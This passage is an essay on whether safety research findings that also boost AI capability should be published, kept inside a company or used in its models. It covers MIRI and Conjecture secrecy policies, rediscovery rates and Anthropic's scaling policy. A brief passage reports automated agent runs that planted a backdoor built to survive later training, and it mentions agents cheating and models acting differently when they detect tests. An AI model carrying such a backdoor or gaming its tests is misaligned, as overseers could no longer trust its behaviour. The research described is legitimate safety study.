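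In "Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?", Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan describe three ways a finding could improve capabilities. A change that makes a network easier to interpret could also make it more capable, though they knew of no case. A finding could inspire someone else's capability work, as research on induction heads did for the H3 architecture. Or a tool could show a capability team sooner whether a model had learned something, letting the team try more versions in the same time.

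The risk of publishing depends on the type of finding. Foundational insights into how networks work carry the most risk, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. Techniques for detecting something inside a model, such as probes, carry less, and more evidence for a known result carries very little. Detection techniques look riskier now than they did in 2023, since Goodfire has used probes to provide training rewards with little compute.

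The test also applies to the choice of audience. Hobbhahn and Chan list four options, from the smallest audience to the largest: a private document for trusted colleagues, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, a preprint, and a conference paper. They think most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar problems. If so, limited sharing can be the best choice even when publication would do more good than harm.

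Limited sharing can be the best choice even when full publication is better than withholding. Suppose, as an invented example, that full publication brings 10 units of safety benefit and C units of harm from faster capability work, while sharing with a few named teams brings 60% of the benefit and 2% of the harm. Publication is then worth 10 − C and limited sharing is worth 6 − 0.02C, so publication is better only if C is below about 4.1. If C is 5, publication is worth 5, limited sharing is worth 5.9, and withholding is worth 0.

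The test has a weakness that Hobbhahn and Chan partly acknowledge. They suspect that the better an interpretability tool is for safety, the more it will also help capability. If the two rise in proportion, comparing them can't show which findings to publish and which to withhold. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whose opinion they include, suggests a narrower question: would a result directly help a capability researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models? Label correction probably would.

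Stephen Casper, another contributor, thinks that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. This advice is useful for choosing a research problem, but it doesn't help once an agent has already made a risky finding.

Anthropic's staff have described a similar case-by-case approach, with a formal review for difficult cases. The procedure itself does not seem to be public.

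### Soares's case for a closed network

Nate Soares supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public forever. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capability, and that making its research private would hold back its growth. But he expected that researchers in any field successful enough to make a real difference to safety would find serious capability improvements first, so they would have to start working in private before they found them.

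Soares wants a cross-organisation network whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance the capability frontier. Readers of his essay suggested ways to run one, including nondisclosure agreements, a central list of trusted people and organisations, and a forum that isn't on the public internet. No such network appears to operate openly on any scale.

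Knowing when to restrict publication is difficult because a finding about a model's internals may be public for a year before anyone sees a use for it.

Choosing the members of a limited-sharing group is hard because many of the people who can test a safety method on a frontier model work for the companies that build those models. A researcher at one of these companies can promise not to use a finding for capability work, but can't make that promise for the company's training team. The company would have to make it, and outsiders would need some way to check that it was kept.

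One reader also objected that if cautious researchers hold back from capability work, people who see no alignment problem will build the most capable systems. This is a stronger argument against leaving capability research than against a closed network. A company could join the network, share its safety findings there and go on building models, as long as it kept those findings out of its capability work.

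### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Soares then led, adopted a stricter policy in 2018. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result inside MIRI unless they explicitly decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

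MIRI was working on basic theory and found it very hard to predict where an idea would lead. It gave interval arithmetic and probability theory as comparisons. Interval arithmetic keeps track of rounding errors by calculating an upper and a lower bound for each answer. It doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it could not have sped up AI. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell which of the two its own results would resemble, so it preferred to delay publishing them, possibly for a very long time.

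The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Some had noticed that they avoided ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether they were dangerous. At closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group, they reported thinking more freely. The policy therefore let them share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its risks only before releasing it.

Checking findings only before external release made sense at MIRI, which had no product to improve. At a frontier company, colleagues include the people most able to turn a finding into a capability gain, so the check has to come before internal sharing as well.

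MIRI expected withholding results to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit, get outside criticism, work with other groups and show donors what it was doing. MIRI also recognised that the longer it waited to publish, the less time others would have to build on a result and the more likely they were to duplicate it.

Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios's *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that MIRI's nondisclosure policy would at least produce data about the consequences of withholding research. It has produced very little. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the main closed project had largely failed. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory, and he didn't mention secrecy as a cause. Most of MIRI's other research was still nondisclosed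 by default. In 2024, when MIRI was turning to policy work, it again said that the project had largely failed.

Outsiders have never seen the research, so they can't tell whether MIRI's policy kept anything dangerous out of circulation, or whether outside critics would have found any flaws sooner. The second possibility deserves some weight, since MIRI had itself predicted that it would lose useful criticism.

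### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, a London AI safety company founded in 2022, wrote a much more detailed policy. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. It sorts projects into three levels:

- secret: only people on a written list may know about the project
- private: members of named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, may know
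- public: anyone may know

Every secret or private project has an access document that lists who knows about it and which facts they may discuss more widely. A coordinator, a role held by chief executive Connor Leahy, has access to everything. Anyone can ask for a new project to start as secret, and the coordinator has to justify a refusal. Every member and the coordinator must agree before a project moves from secret to private. Every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders must agree before it becomes public.

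Conjecture's policy treats even some small disclosures as hazardous. Staff may not reveal that Conjecture uses a published technique to train networks faster, or even that it is interested in one, because this would draw attention to the technique. By that standard, publishing a result without the method behind it still reveals valuable information.

Conjecture limited access because secrets are harder to keep as more people know them. If findings are shared with three named safety teams of ten people each, and each person has a 99% chance of keeping them all secret, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. At 95% each, it rises to 79%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but it suggests that even limited sharing can be risky.

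Readers of the policy mostly worried about speed. One thought that consensus decisions would slow the company down and that outside advisers might take months over something that should take days. The same reader pointed out that if only the chief executive knew every secret, he would have nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with. Another noticed that the more people knew a secret, the harder it would be to relax the rules on it.

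*Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work* (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022) reported that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar policy, and that Conjecture knew of only one that had adopted such a policy privately. Conjecture also decided to publish its non-hazardous work faster and with less polish, because it had spent too long perfecting it and wanted criticism sooner. In March 2026, Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing. There appears to be no public assessment of whether the policy ever prevented a leak or how much it slowed research, so its main legacy is a set of rules that other organisations can copy.

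### The case for openness

Far fewer people work on safety than on capability, so a useful safety paper should speed up safety by a larger proportion. This argument is convincing for a finding that mainly safety researchers would use, but for a general training method, the imbalance can favor capability. Hobbhahn and Chan point out that most people in machine learning don't care about alignment, so most readers of a widely circulated paper will be more interested in what it does for capability.

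Another argument for publication is that tools improve through wide use. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one reader compared interpretability tools to early cars and to PyTorch, a programming library for training neural networks that thousands of people have corrected and extended. The reader would accept capability arriving six months earlier if, five years on, everyone could easily look inside their models. The argument is strong for tools that inspect models, since they need many users with different problems. It is weaker for training recipes, which need far fewer contributors and which one company can use alone.

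Secrecy can also harm a young field. Newcomers can't learn from work they can't see, and they need publications of their own to get noticed. Ben Pace, commenting on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), a forum post linking to MIRI's announcement, called closed-by-default research a bad strategy for building an alignment field. Sharing with named teams keeps much of the expert criticism, but it favours people who already have the right contacts. A frontier company with a large safety staff can cope with these restrictions better than MIRI could, but the outsiders who depend on its results can't.

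The evidence so far suggests that most individual results have little effect on capability. But Hobbhahn and Chan expect a few findings to account for most of the impact, both good and bad. Publishing five minor results without harm is therefore very weak evidence that publishing a major one would be safe.

### What automation changes

A human team might make five publication decisions a year, but an agent system can produce 1,601 methods in one study. Suppose each result independently has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being a major capability advance. Five results would have about a 0.5% chance of including one, while 1,601 would have about an 80% chance. The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, and the true chance for that study was probably much lower because the 1,601 methods were far from independent, with many being variations on the same idea. But publishing everything because a typical result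 is harmless becomes a worse policy as the number of results grows.

Reviewing each of 1,601 methods as carefully as Conjecture planned to, with a panel of outside experts, would be impractical. Conjecture's practice of classifying whole projects is more useful here, because people find it easier to keep one secret than many. A company could set a default disclosure level for each search before it starts, then make exceptions for the few methods flagged during triage. For example, it might make a search for better honesty training public by default and a search for ways to learn from unreliable labels private.

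Releasing code raises a different problem, because it lets other people generate their own findings. Anthropic's release of the August system is the clearest case. A search with five agents running for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each, costs about $960 in model fees. Training 150 methods takes another 75 processor-hours, not counting the tests. A capability team could swap in coding benchmarks and run its own search, though nobody seems to have reported how well this works.

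It would therefore make little sense for a company to release such a system and then guard an ordinary method that the system found. Nearly all the August methods against sycophancy used the same general approach, so a second search would quite likely find that approach too, even if it didn't find the same exact method.

The release still looks right to me on balance.

Publication gives outside safety researchers the forum, the monitors and the scoring program, which would take them a long time to build. Large capability teams gain less because they already run their own agents, and smaller ones can find similar systems elsewhere. The balance would change if a company built a system much better at finding capability gains than anything public. The company could then publish the safety benchmarks and monitors, and share the rest only with named teams.

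If a company leaves a method out of its report but releases the agents' full logs, anyone can recover the method's code and scores from them. But outside researchers need the logs to check for cheating. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method papers and scores for findings already cleared for release, and let a few outside teams inspect the complete logs.

### Four findings

The table applies these considerations to four hypothetical findings, assuming that each is new and that its effect has survived a second test.

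| Finding | What sharing does for safety | What capability developers would learn | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety fix: matched true and false statements that make a model more honest | Other developers can fix the same failure | Very little | Publish the method and code |
| General training method: label correction that also adds 1.5 points in mathematics | Helps safety teams that train on unreliable labels | A method they can try on many tasks | Share it with named safety teams while testing it on larger models |
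| Elicitation method: a way of questioning a model that reveals much better coding ability | Evaluators can measure dangerous abilities more accurately | A gain they can use the same day, without training | Give it to evaluators and other developers' safety teams immediately |
| Efficiency gain: a procedure that halves the computing power needed for all fine-tuning | Makes safety experiments cheaper | How to train their own models more cheaply | Keep it inside the company, with restricted access |

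The general training method is the hardest case to decide. If the gain disappears on larger models, or a literature search finds the same idea, the company should publish. Both were reasons to publish the real April method, which resembled established techniques and showed no clear benefit in production.

The elicitation method is the most urgent to share. Until evaluators have it, they may underestimate how dangerous a model is, and a user could discover the same method at any time. The company can also announce that earlier tests underestimated the model without explaining how it knows.

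How widely to share the efficiency gain depends on what it makes cheaper. If it lowers only the cost of alignment training, as with the 2,400 examples that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, publication looks much better, because smaller developers could then afford to align their models more thoroughly.

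## How long a finding can be kept inside one company

A company that wants to contain a finding needs one barrier between its safety team and the people who train its commercial models, and another between the company and everyone else. The finding can pass from the safety team to the people training those models within an afternoon, without anyone breaking a rule. Even if every employee keeps the secret from outsiders, a rival may make the same discovery.

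### From the safety team to the model builders

Safety methods often reach a company's product team because someone has to test them, as in the Claude Sonnet 4.0 trial by Wen and colleagues and the August run on Opus 4.8. Tests like these need the product team's code and saved models, so some of that team will probably learn what the method is and whether it worked. A company could have one or two named engineers run every such test, but they would still remember the method when they returned to their usual work.

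Agents pass findings on through shared files. Each August agent started every iteration in a fresh session, so it relied on its memory file, the team's literature survey and the code on the forum. An agent working on coding ability could pick up a method from the same files without any employee's involvement. The April agents did best when the system copied every finding into every workspace, which is also the worst arrangement for containment. Letting safety agents read the capability team's files, but not the reverse, would be a reasonable compromise.

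A finding gets harder to delete the longer it stays on a forum, because other agents extend its code and post the results under new names. A company that withdrew the original would also have to trace everything built on it.

If a company trains a future model on the agents' logs, the model might learn a method the company has put on hold and suggest it to someone on the product team or, after release, to a customer who works for a rival. Nobody seems to have tested how easily this happens. A model may learn little from one log in a huge training set, but a team that tries 150 variations on one idea produces 150 logs about it. The company can leave those logs out of its training data, provided it labels them when it first puts the finding on hold.

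### From the company to its rivals

Employees who change jobs can't legally take code with them, but they remember which ideas worked. *ResearchGym* (2026) offers some indication of how useful an idea is without its code. It gave GPT-5 agents five machine-learning problems from published papers and hid each paper's solution. Even when the agents received a short description of the hidden idea, their results fell short of the older methods they were supposed to beat. On one problem, the agent planned the right kind of data generator but never got it to produce any data, and scored 71 compared with 4,101 for the published method.

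Those agents had 12 hours and $10 in model fees, and GPT-5 is over a year old, so a human expert or a newer agent would probably do better. August's methods would also be easier to rebuild from memory, since each one trains a small model in half an hour.

A method would be much easier to steal than a model. A frontier model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, so limits on outgoing data can at least slow a thief down, but the code and a paper describing the method would fit in an email.

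How much a released model reveals depends on the finding. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect its architecture, so a learned attention sink would be visible even if the developer never mentioned it. Customers of a closed model see only its answers, speed and price. They might stumble on a prompting trick, but label correction would leave almost no sign in the finished model. Rivals can also get some of the benefit without knowing the method by training their own model on the better model's answers, which is called distillation.

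### Whether similar agents find similar things

Other groups can rediscover a finding without any leak, and the clearest evidence of this comes from software security. People who find a security flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have traditionally been able to report it privately so that maintainers can fix it before attackers hear of it. In *Significant raise of reports*, Willy Tarreau (2026) wrote that the kernel's security list used to get two or three reports a week and was now getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. The list was also receiving duplicates every day, which had never happened before. Another maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman, posting as greg k-h (2026), said that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

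The Linux kernel project has responded by telling people in its documentation to treat flaws found with AI tools as public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*.

Training methods should take longer to rediscover than software bugs. People searching an operating system's kernel for bugs all read the same code, and the flaw is already in it. A training method has to be invented and tested, and rivals work on different models. There are also far more bug hunters than frontier AI companies.

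The *ResearchGym* experiment is closer to safety research, and its agents did converge on similar methods. One problem was to teach a model new tasks without making it forget old ones. In more than 20 runs, every agent combined a small trainable add-on with a penalty for changing whatever had mattered in earlier tasks. Each gave its method a new name. The same pattern appeared in the other four problems, although the instructions left the approach open. However, only 1 of the 15 main runs beat the best existing method, so agents that used the same approach did not all succeed with it.

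The most direct evidence from safety research is *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post by the alignment team at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. The team gives four to six Claude agents a task and a score to raise. A run typically lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred submissions, which the agents can read and build on. The team describes three runs and reports that independent reruns converged on the same strategies and failures.

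In one run, the agents had to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) that would survive later training. They found the test too easy and built harder ones. When the team repeated the run with one fewer agent, the new agents did the same and tried equivalent strategies.

Another task was to gather evidence that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. The rerun used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, had a different number of agents, and lasted 16 hours instead of 6. In both runs, agents noticed that part of Inspect, a software package for testing models, had a Claude model written into its code. They then calculated what share of Inspect's code changes Claude had written and made that their main evidence. Nobody had suggested this, and it is surprising that such a specific idea came up in both runs.

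Still, the evidence is limited. The team reran only two of the three runs, once each, and reported no numerical measure of similarity. All the agents were Claude models, so the reruns are weak evidence of what a rival's model would do.

The numbers are much larger in the August study, where one approach accounted for 98% of the sycophancy methods and one for 95% of the power-seeking methods. Chen and colleagues found that one training method dominated for each of the ten failures, though not always the same one. These percentages exaggerate how alike separate companies' agents would be, because agents on the same team shared a survey, a leaderboard and one another's code.

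But sharing can't be the whole explanation, because when Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of ideas before any experiments, the ideas already clustered around a few directions, such as self-training. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, however, August's agents switched from ordinary fine-tuning to preference optimisation once it scored better.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared agents' proposals with recent papers by people. The agents covered the same research directions but proposed almost none of the approaches in the papers. If one company's agents discover something, a rival's agents may therefore be more likely to find it than the rival's human researchers are.

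It is also unsettled whether different models think alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) claimed that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, object that it compared those answers with answers to unrelated prompts, and that any two replies to the same question look alike by that standard. They also found that changing the prompt reliably produced more variety. They claim only that the published evidence doesn't establish that models are alike, not that models are diverse.

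### Quick rediscovery or nothing new

If agents do converge on the same findings, there are two different arguments against withholding them. One is that a finding is new but rivals' agents will soon make it too, so secrecy would preserve only a short lead. The other is that the finding was already implicit in published work and the agent only combined existing results, so there was never much to protect.

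The kernel reports support the argument from quick rediscovery, because the flaws were unknown until several people found them at the same time. The August results fit the other argument better, because Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature, and the sycophancy methods followed an approach published in 2023. *ResearchGym* similarly suggests that its agents often took their approach from the code they were given.

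The value of a short delay depends on whether the finding is already implicit in published work. If rivals are about to rediscover an elicitation method, keeping it secret for even three weeks could give evaluators time to retest a dangerous model. But when the method is already implicit in the literature, the delay mostly holds up other safety researchers. Restricting access inside the company would also achieve little, since the product team can read the same papers.

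Both arguments can also be overstated, because nearly everyone may find the same general approach while only a few find a version of it worth having. On sycophancy, the agents restricted to standard fine-tuning could also train on the model's own answers, but they did far worse than the unrestricted agents.

To estimate how easily others could find a method it has kept private, a company could repeat the search that produced it. It would give new agents the same problem, without the original forum or logs, and count how many found the method. Some runs would include the literature survey and others would not, and some would use another developer's model. If agents found the method only with the survey, it was probably implicit in the literature. If they found it without the survey, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model may have read the same papers during training. A model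 trained before those papers came out would give a clearer comparison.

Ten repeats of an August search would cost about $9,600 in model fees. If none found the method, each search could still have up to a 26% chance of success, so a company would need more repeats before counting on a finding to stay secret. The tests would also have to run inside the company, because sending the wrong hint to a rival's model could give the finding away.

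In a slower test, a company could keep a dated, sealed list of the findings it withholds and record when each one first appears in public. After a year or two, it would know how long its findings stayed secret, at least for those that rivals published. No company appears to have released such a record.

### The lag of open-weight models

For now, the best public indicator of how long a company can keep a finding to itself is how long developers of open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months.

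*How far behind are open models* measures how long an open model takes to match each score a closed model has reached. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag was roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The longer figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers may be tuning their models to the public tests.

The lag measures overall capability, not the spread of any one method. A developer can catch up through distillation or better data without finding a rival's method, or it can find the method within a month and remain behind because it has fewer processors. The lag is counted from a closed model's release, by which time its developer may have known the method for months. The figures also leave out other closed companies, which are the rivals most likely to rediscover a frontier finding.

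The closest example of a single technique spreading between companies is OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. OpenAI kept the details of its training private, yet DeepSeek's R1 matched several of o1-preview's scores about 4.3 months later. But OpenAI had announced that the approach worked, which gave competitors a valuable clue they wouldn't get from a company withholding a finding.

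### An illustrative exclusive period

A simple model shows how rediscovery and leaks combine. Suppose a company has four rivals, each expected to rediscover a finding after 12 months, and expects a leak after 24 months. If these events are independent and equally likely in every month, their monthly rates add up:

expected exclusive period = 1 / (4/12 + 1/24) ≈ 2.7 months

The finding has about a one-in-ten chance of staying exclusive for six months. There is an eight-in-nine chance that a rival's discovery ends the exclusive period before a leak does, so better security helps little. Preventing all leaks would extend the average period only to 3 months. If no rivals were searching, the average would be 24 months and would depend only on security.

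Withholding a method can slow its spread long after one competitor has it. If nothing leaks and each rival also withholds it, the first rival finds it after 3 months on average, the second after 7, the third after 13 and the fourth after 25.

Correlation between agents changes these numbers in opposite ways. If a rival's agents resemble the company's own, the company's discovery suggests that the rival will soon make it too, so the 12-month estimate is too long. But if the four rivals' agents resemble one another, they have fewer independent chances of making the discovery early, and only one if they are identical.

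| How rivals search | Expected time for each rival | Expected exclusive period |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 months | 2.7 months |
| Half of each rival's chance comes from events that reach all four | 12 months | 4 months |
| All four find it together | 12 months | 8 months |
| Independently, with agents like the company's own | 3 months | 0.7 months |
| All four find it together, with agents like the company's own | 3 months | 2.7 months |

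The first and last rows have the same exclusive period, but the finding usually spreads gradually among independent rivals, while all four identical rivals get it on the same day unless it leaks first.

All these inputs are invented, but running the search repeatedly could turn the 12-month guess into an estimate. If each search has a 5% chance of finding the method, the expected wait is 20 months for a rival that runs one search a month and two months for a rival that runs ten independent searches a month. A rival's computing budget may matter as much as how closely its agents resemble the company's. Assuming constant rates overstates how long the finding would stay secret, because agents are improving and other people keep publishing parts of the answer.

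A company that puts a finding on hold could set an expiry date, perhaps three months away. To extend the hold, the safety lead would have to renew it based on any new evidence about what rivals know. Without an expiry date, the company might keep restricting its own safety researchers' access to something that everyone else already had.

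## Whether a safety-focused company should use such findings in its own models

When a hold on a finding runs out, the company has to decide whether to use the finding itself. Suppose the company says it builds frontier models for the sake of safety, and its safety agents have discovered an unpublished training method that would improve its next model. Using the method could speed up a race that the company says it wants to slow, but not using it gives up an advantage that a less careful rival may soon have. Whoever makes the decision will find it easier to settle the principle before there is a particular finding to decide about.

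Anthropic is the obvious example because it has written more than its rivals about why a safety-focused company should be at the frontier. It does not seem to have said how those reasons apply to discoveries made by its safety agents.

### The case for using the finding

The case for using such findings begins with the need for access to frontier models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons to do safety research on them. The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods, such as having two models debate each other, don't work on small models. Researchers also need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If large models are dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Anthropic adds that ordinary customer access isn't enough for interpretability or training experiments, so the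 company has to build the models itself.

*The Checklist*, an AI safety essay written from inside Anthropic, applies this reasoning to research methods. It lists missing out on "a bunch of smaller improvements to our methods" among the things that could threaten the company's safety work. A useful finding from a safety agent would be one of those improvements.

The research argument is a good one for staying near the frontier, but a weaker one for gaining another month or two. The August agents worked mostly on small models. The trial that cast doubt on April's label-correction method did need a production model, but the one it used, Claude Sonnet 4.0, was almost a year old when the study came out. In a 2023 online discussion, a commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front for its research, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the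 race. The account is second-hand, but the research argument best supports that position.

The next step in the argument is that a company can use a lead to proceed more cautiously. In his September essay, Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A company that is ahead can take some of that time without anyone else's agreement.

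One precedent is Anthropic's handling of the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022. The company put safety research ahead of public release. By March 2023 it had begun deploying Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Another reason to be ahead is influence. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which careful companies succeed commercially and others copy them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. The best-documented example of this influence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

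But the leading model in September 2023 was OpenAI's GPT-4, so that example shows the influence of a serious competitor, not of a leader. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind. Being ahead also gives a company limited influence over governments. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all supported the September essay, while President Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The White House accord later that month did endorse steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators. A Claude model two months more advanced probably would not have changed any of these reactions.

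If rivals are likely to find the method themselves within about three months, a company that declines to use it delays its spread only briefly. But using it would also give the company only a brief advantage, which limits any extra time it hoped to spend on caution. Early rediscovery therefore makes the decision less important without favouring either choice.

### The case against

When one company releases a better model, the others must improve theirs to keep their customers. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic is already winning the race, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has told investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He doubts that such a company should set the pace. His objection holds even if everyone is sincere. If there are both commercial and safety reasons to use every finding, outsiders can't tell which motivated the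 decision, and the company's leaders may not be sure themselves.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, which encourages others to run both races. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a bad tradeoff, especially if a company can set an example from second place.

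Using a finding in a product also helps the finding spread, because engineers change jobs and competitors can distill the model. A company that uses a finding to gain a lead therefore shortens the time it can expect to keep that lead.

Using such findings can also change what the safety team studies. Suppose the label-correction method goes into a coding product, and the company rewards the team with more processors. The following year, the team must choose between a project on better reward models and one on whether models behave differently when they detect signs of a test. The first project is more likely to earn the team more processors. The team's research could drift toward such projects without anyone acting in bad faith, and agents could speed up the drift because changing their objective takes minutes.

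In 2023, Anthropic suggested that the same incentive may also have a benefit, because developers may invest more in safety if alignment research makes their models more valuable. Both effects could be real, since a company might spend more on safety research overall while concentrating the extra money on projects that also improve its products. There seems to be no public data on either effect.

Some advocates of regulation go further and argue that technical safety research can raise the overall risk. They say that companies with better models improve faster, because they attract more investment and have better research tools. Reckless companies are more dangerous than careful ones and also develop faster. Without regulation, mainly the careful companies adopt new safety measures. Each advance in safety research therefore slows the careful companies further, they conclude, and makes it more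 likely that a reckless one will lead.

The argument's weakest premise, as at least one supporter acknowledges, is that careful companies develop more slowly. Extra tests do take time and computing power, and a failed test can force a company to retrain a model. But Anthropic has become one of the leading developers despite its reputation for caution. Capability-relevant findings weaken the premise further, because a careful company whose safety research also produces better training methods can make up some of the time it loses. The argument then supports careful companies using their findings, provided they remain careful once they are ahead.

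### What Anthropic's pause commitment says about leads

The changes to Anthropic's policy offer some evidence on that condition. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised that if a new model became at least as capable as one that required stronger security, the company would pause training until that security was ready.

The promise always had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic reasoned that its contribution to the risk would then be small. It would still have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

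In February 2026, Anthropic made most of this conditional on its competitors. The first three rows below summarise an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the last row is a case the appendix leaves out.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
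| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| Nobody has a clear lead, and at least one competitor has weak protections | No commitment to delay |

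A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic narrowed the related threshold in its policy so that a model no longer crosses it if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be much slower without AI tools.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also cited slow government action, capability thresholds that had proved ambiguous, and security requirements that no company might be able to meet alone. An employee who had pushed for the change wrote that the old policy had always been open to revision, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment.

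In April, Anthropic clarified in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. By July, the appendix included a statement that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases other than those listed. Anthropic could keep that statement of intent without ever pausing.

The first row of the table is still a promise to use a lead for caution, and in principle to use all of it, although people often describe the February change as the end of the pause commitment. But Anthropic alone judges whether it has a significant lead, and it admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies. In a close race, it could sincerely conclude that the promise had never come into force. There appears to be no public case of the clause causing a delay.

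Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher capability levels, where the old commitments would have been hardest to keep. That was more honest than waiting to break them, but it means the company relaxed the rule before it became difficult to follow.

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz finds the record mixed, with some good decisions that required sacrifice, some bad ones, and some forced by circumstances that outsiders couldn't easily see. Anthropic clearly showed restraint when it delayed the first Claude, but it had no established product to protect at the time. These examples don't prove that companies rarely give up their leads to be cautious, but they do mean that a company shouldn't justify using a finding by pointing to caution it might exercise later, unless it says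 how much and when.

### A finding worth two months

A method that brought a company's next model forward by two months would be a very large finding. If AI capabilities double every four months, two months of progress is a 41% improvement, or about seven 5% gains compounded. No published finding from a safety agent comes close. The numbers below are illustrative.

First, imagine that the company trails the leader by three months. If it uses the method, it trails by one month, and the best model in the world still arrives on the same day. The company's safety researchers can work with models two months more advanced, and the frontier hasn't moved. More generally:

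months the frontier moves = max(0, gain − gap)

A company that was only one month behind would move the frontier by one month, because it would overtake the leader.

Even the company three months behind may do harm by using the method, because doing so cuts the leader's lead from three months to one. If the leader follows a rule like Anthropic's, under which it delays only while it has a significant lead, it may lose two months in which it could have delayed. This does no harm if the leader would have released its model immediately anyway. The leader might also learn the method from the new product, which could move the frontier forward by up to two months after all.

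Suppose the company leads its closest rival by three months. Without the method, its next model would be ready on 1 March, and the rival would reach the same level on 1 June. With the method, the company's model would be ready on 1 January.

| Release date | Testing time without the method | Testing time with the method | Arrival compared with 1 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | Model not ready | None | 2 months early |
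| 1 March | None | 2 months | The same |
| 1 May | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months late |
| 1 June | 3 months | 5 months | 3 months late |

The method gives the company two extra months to test the finished model, provided it waits until at least March to release it. Releasing the model in January would move the frontier forward by two months, and safety would gain nothing from the larger lead. But the model would be worth most commercially in January, because no rival would match it for five months.

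However, delaying a model's public release is cautious only if the model isn't speeding up capability work in the meantime. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that, after the September essay, Elon Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. In this example, the company could keep the model private until March while using it for capability research in January and February. The public would notice nothing until the next model arrived early.

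A company also has to know whether it is leading or trailing. If it thinks it is equally likely to be in the lead or three months behind, using the method moves the frontier by one month on average. Companies can see their own unreleased models but not their rivals', which could make them think they are further ahead than they are. But a company that wants to use a finding has an incentive to believe it is behind.

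### Rules for limited use

The company could choose something between full use and no use. It could restrict the method to models for safety research, wait until rivals have it, or use it and accept a delay fixed in advance.

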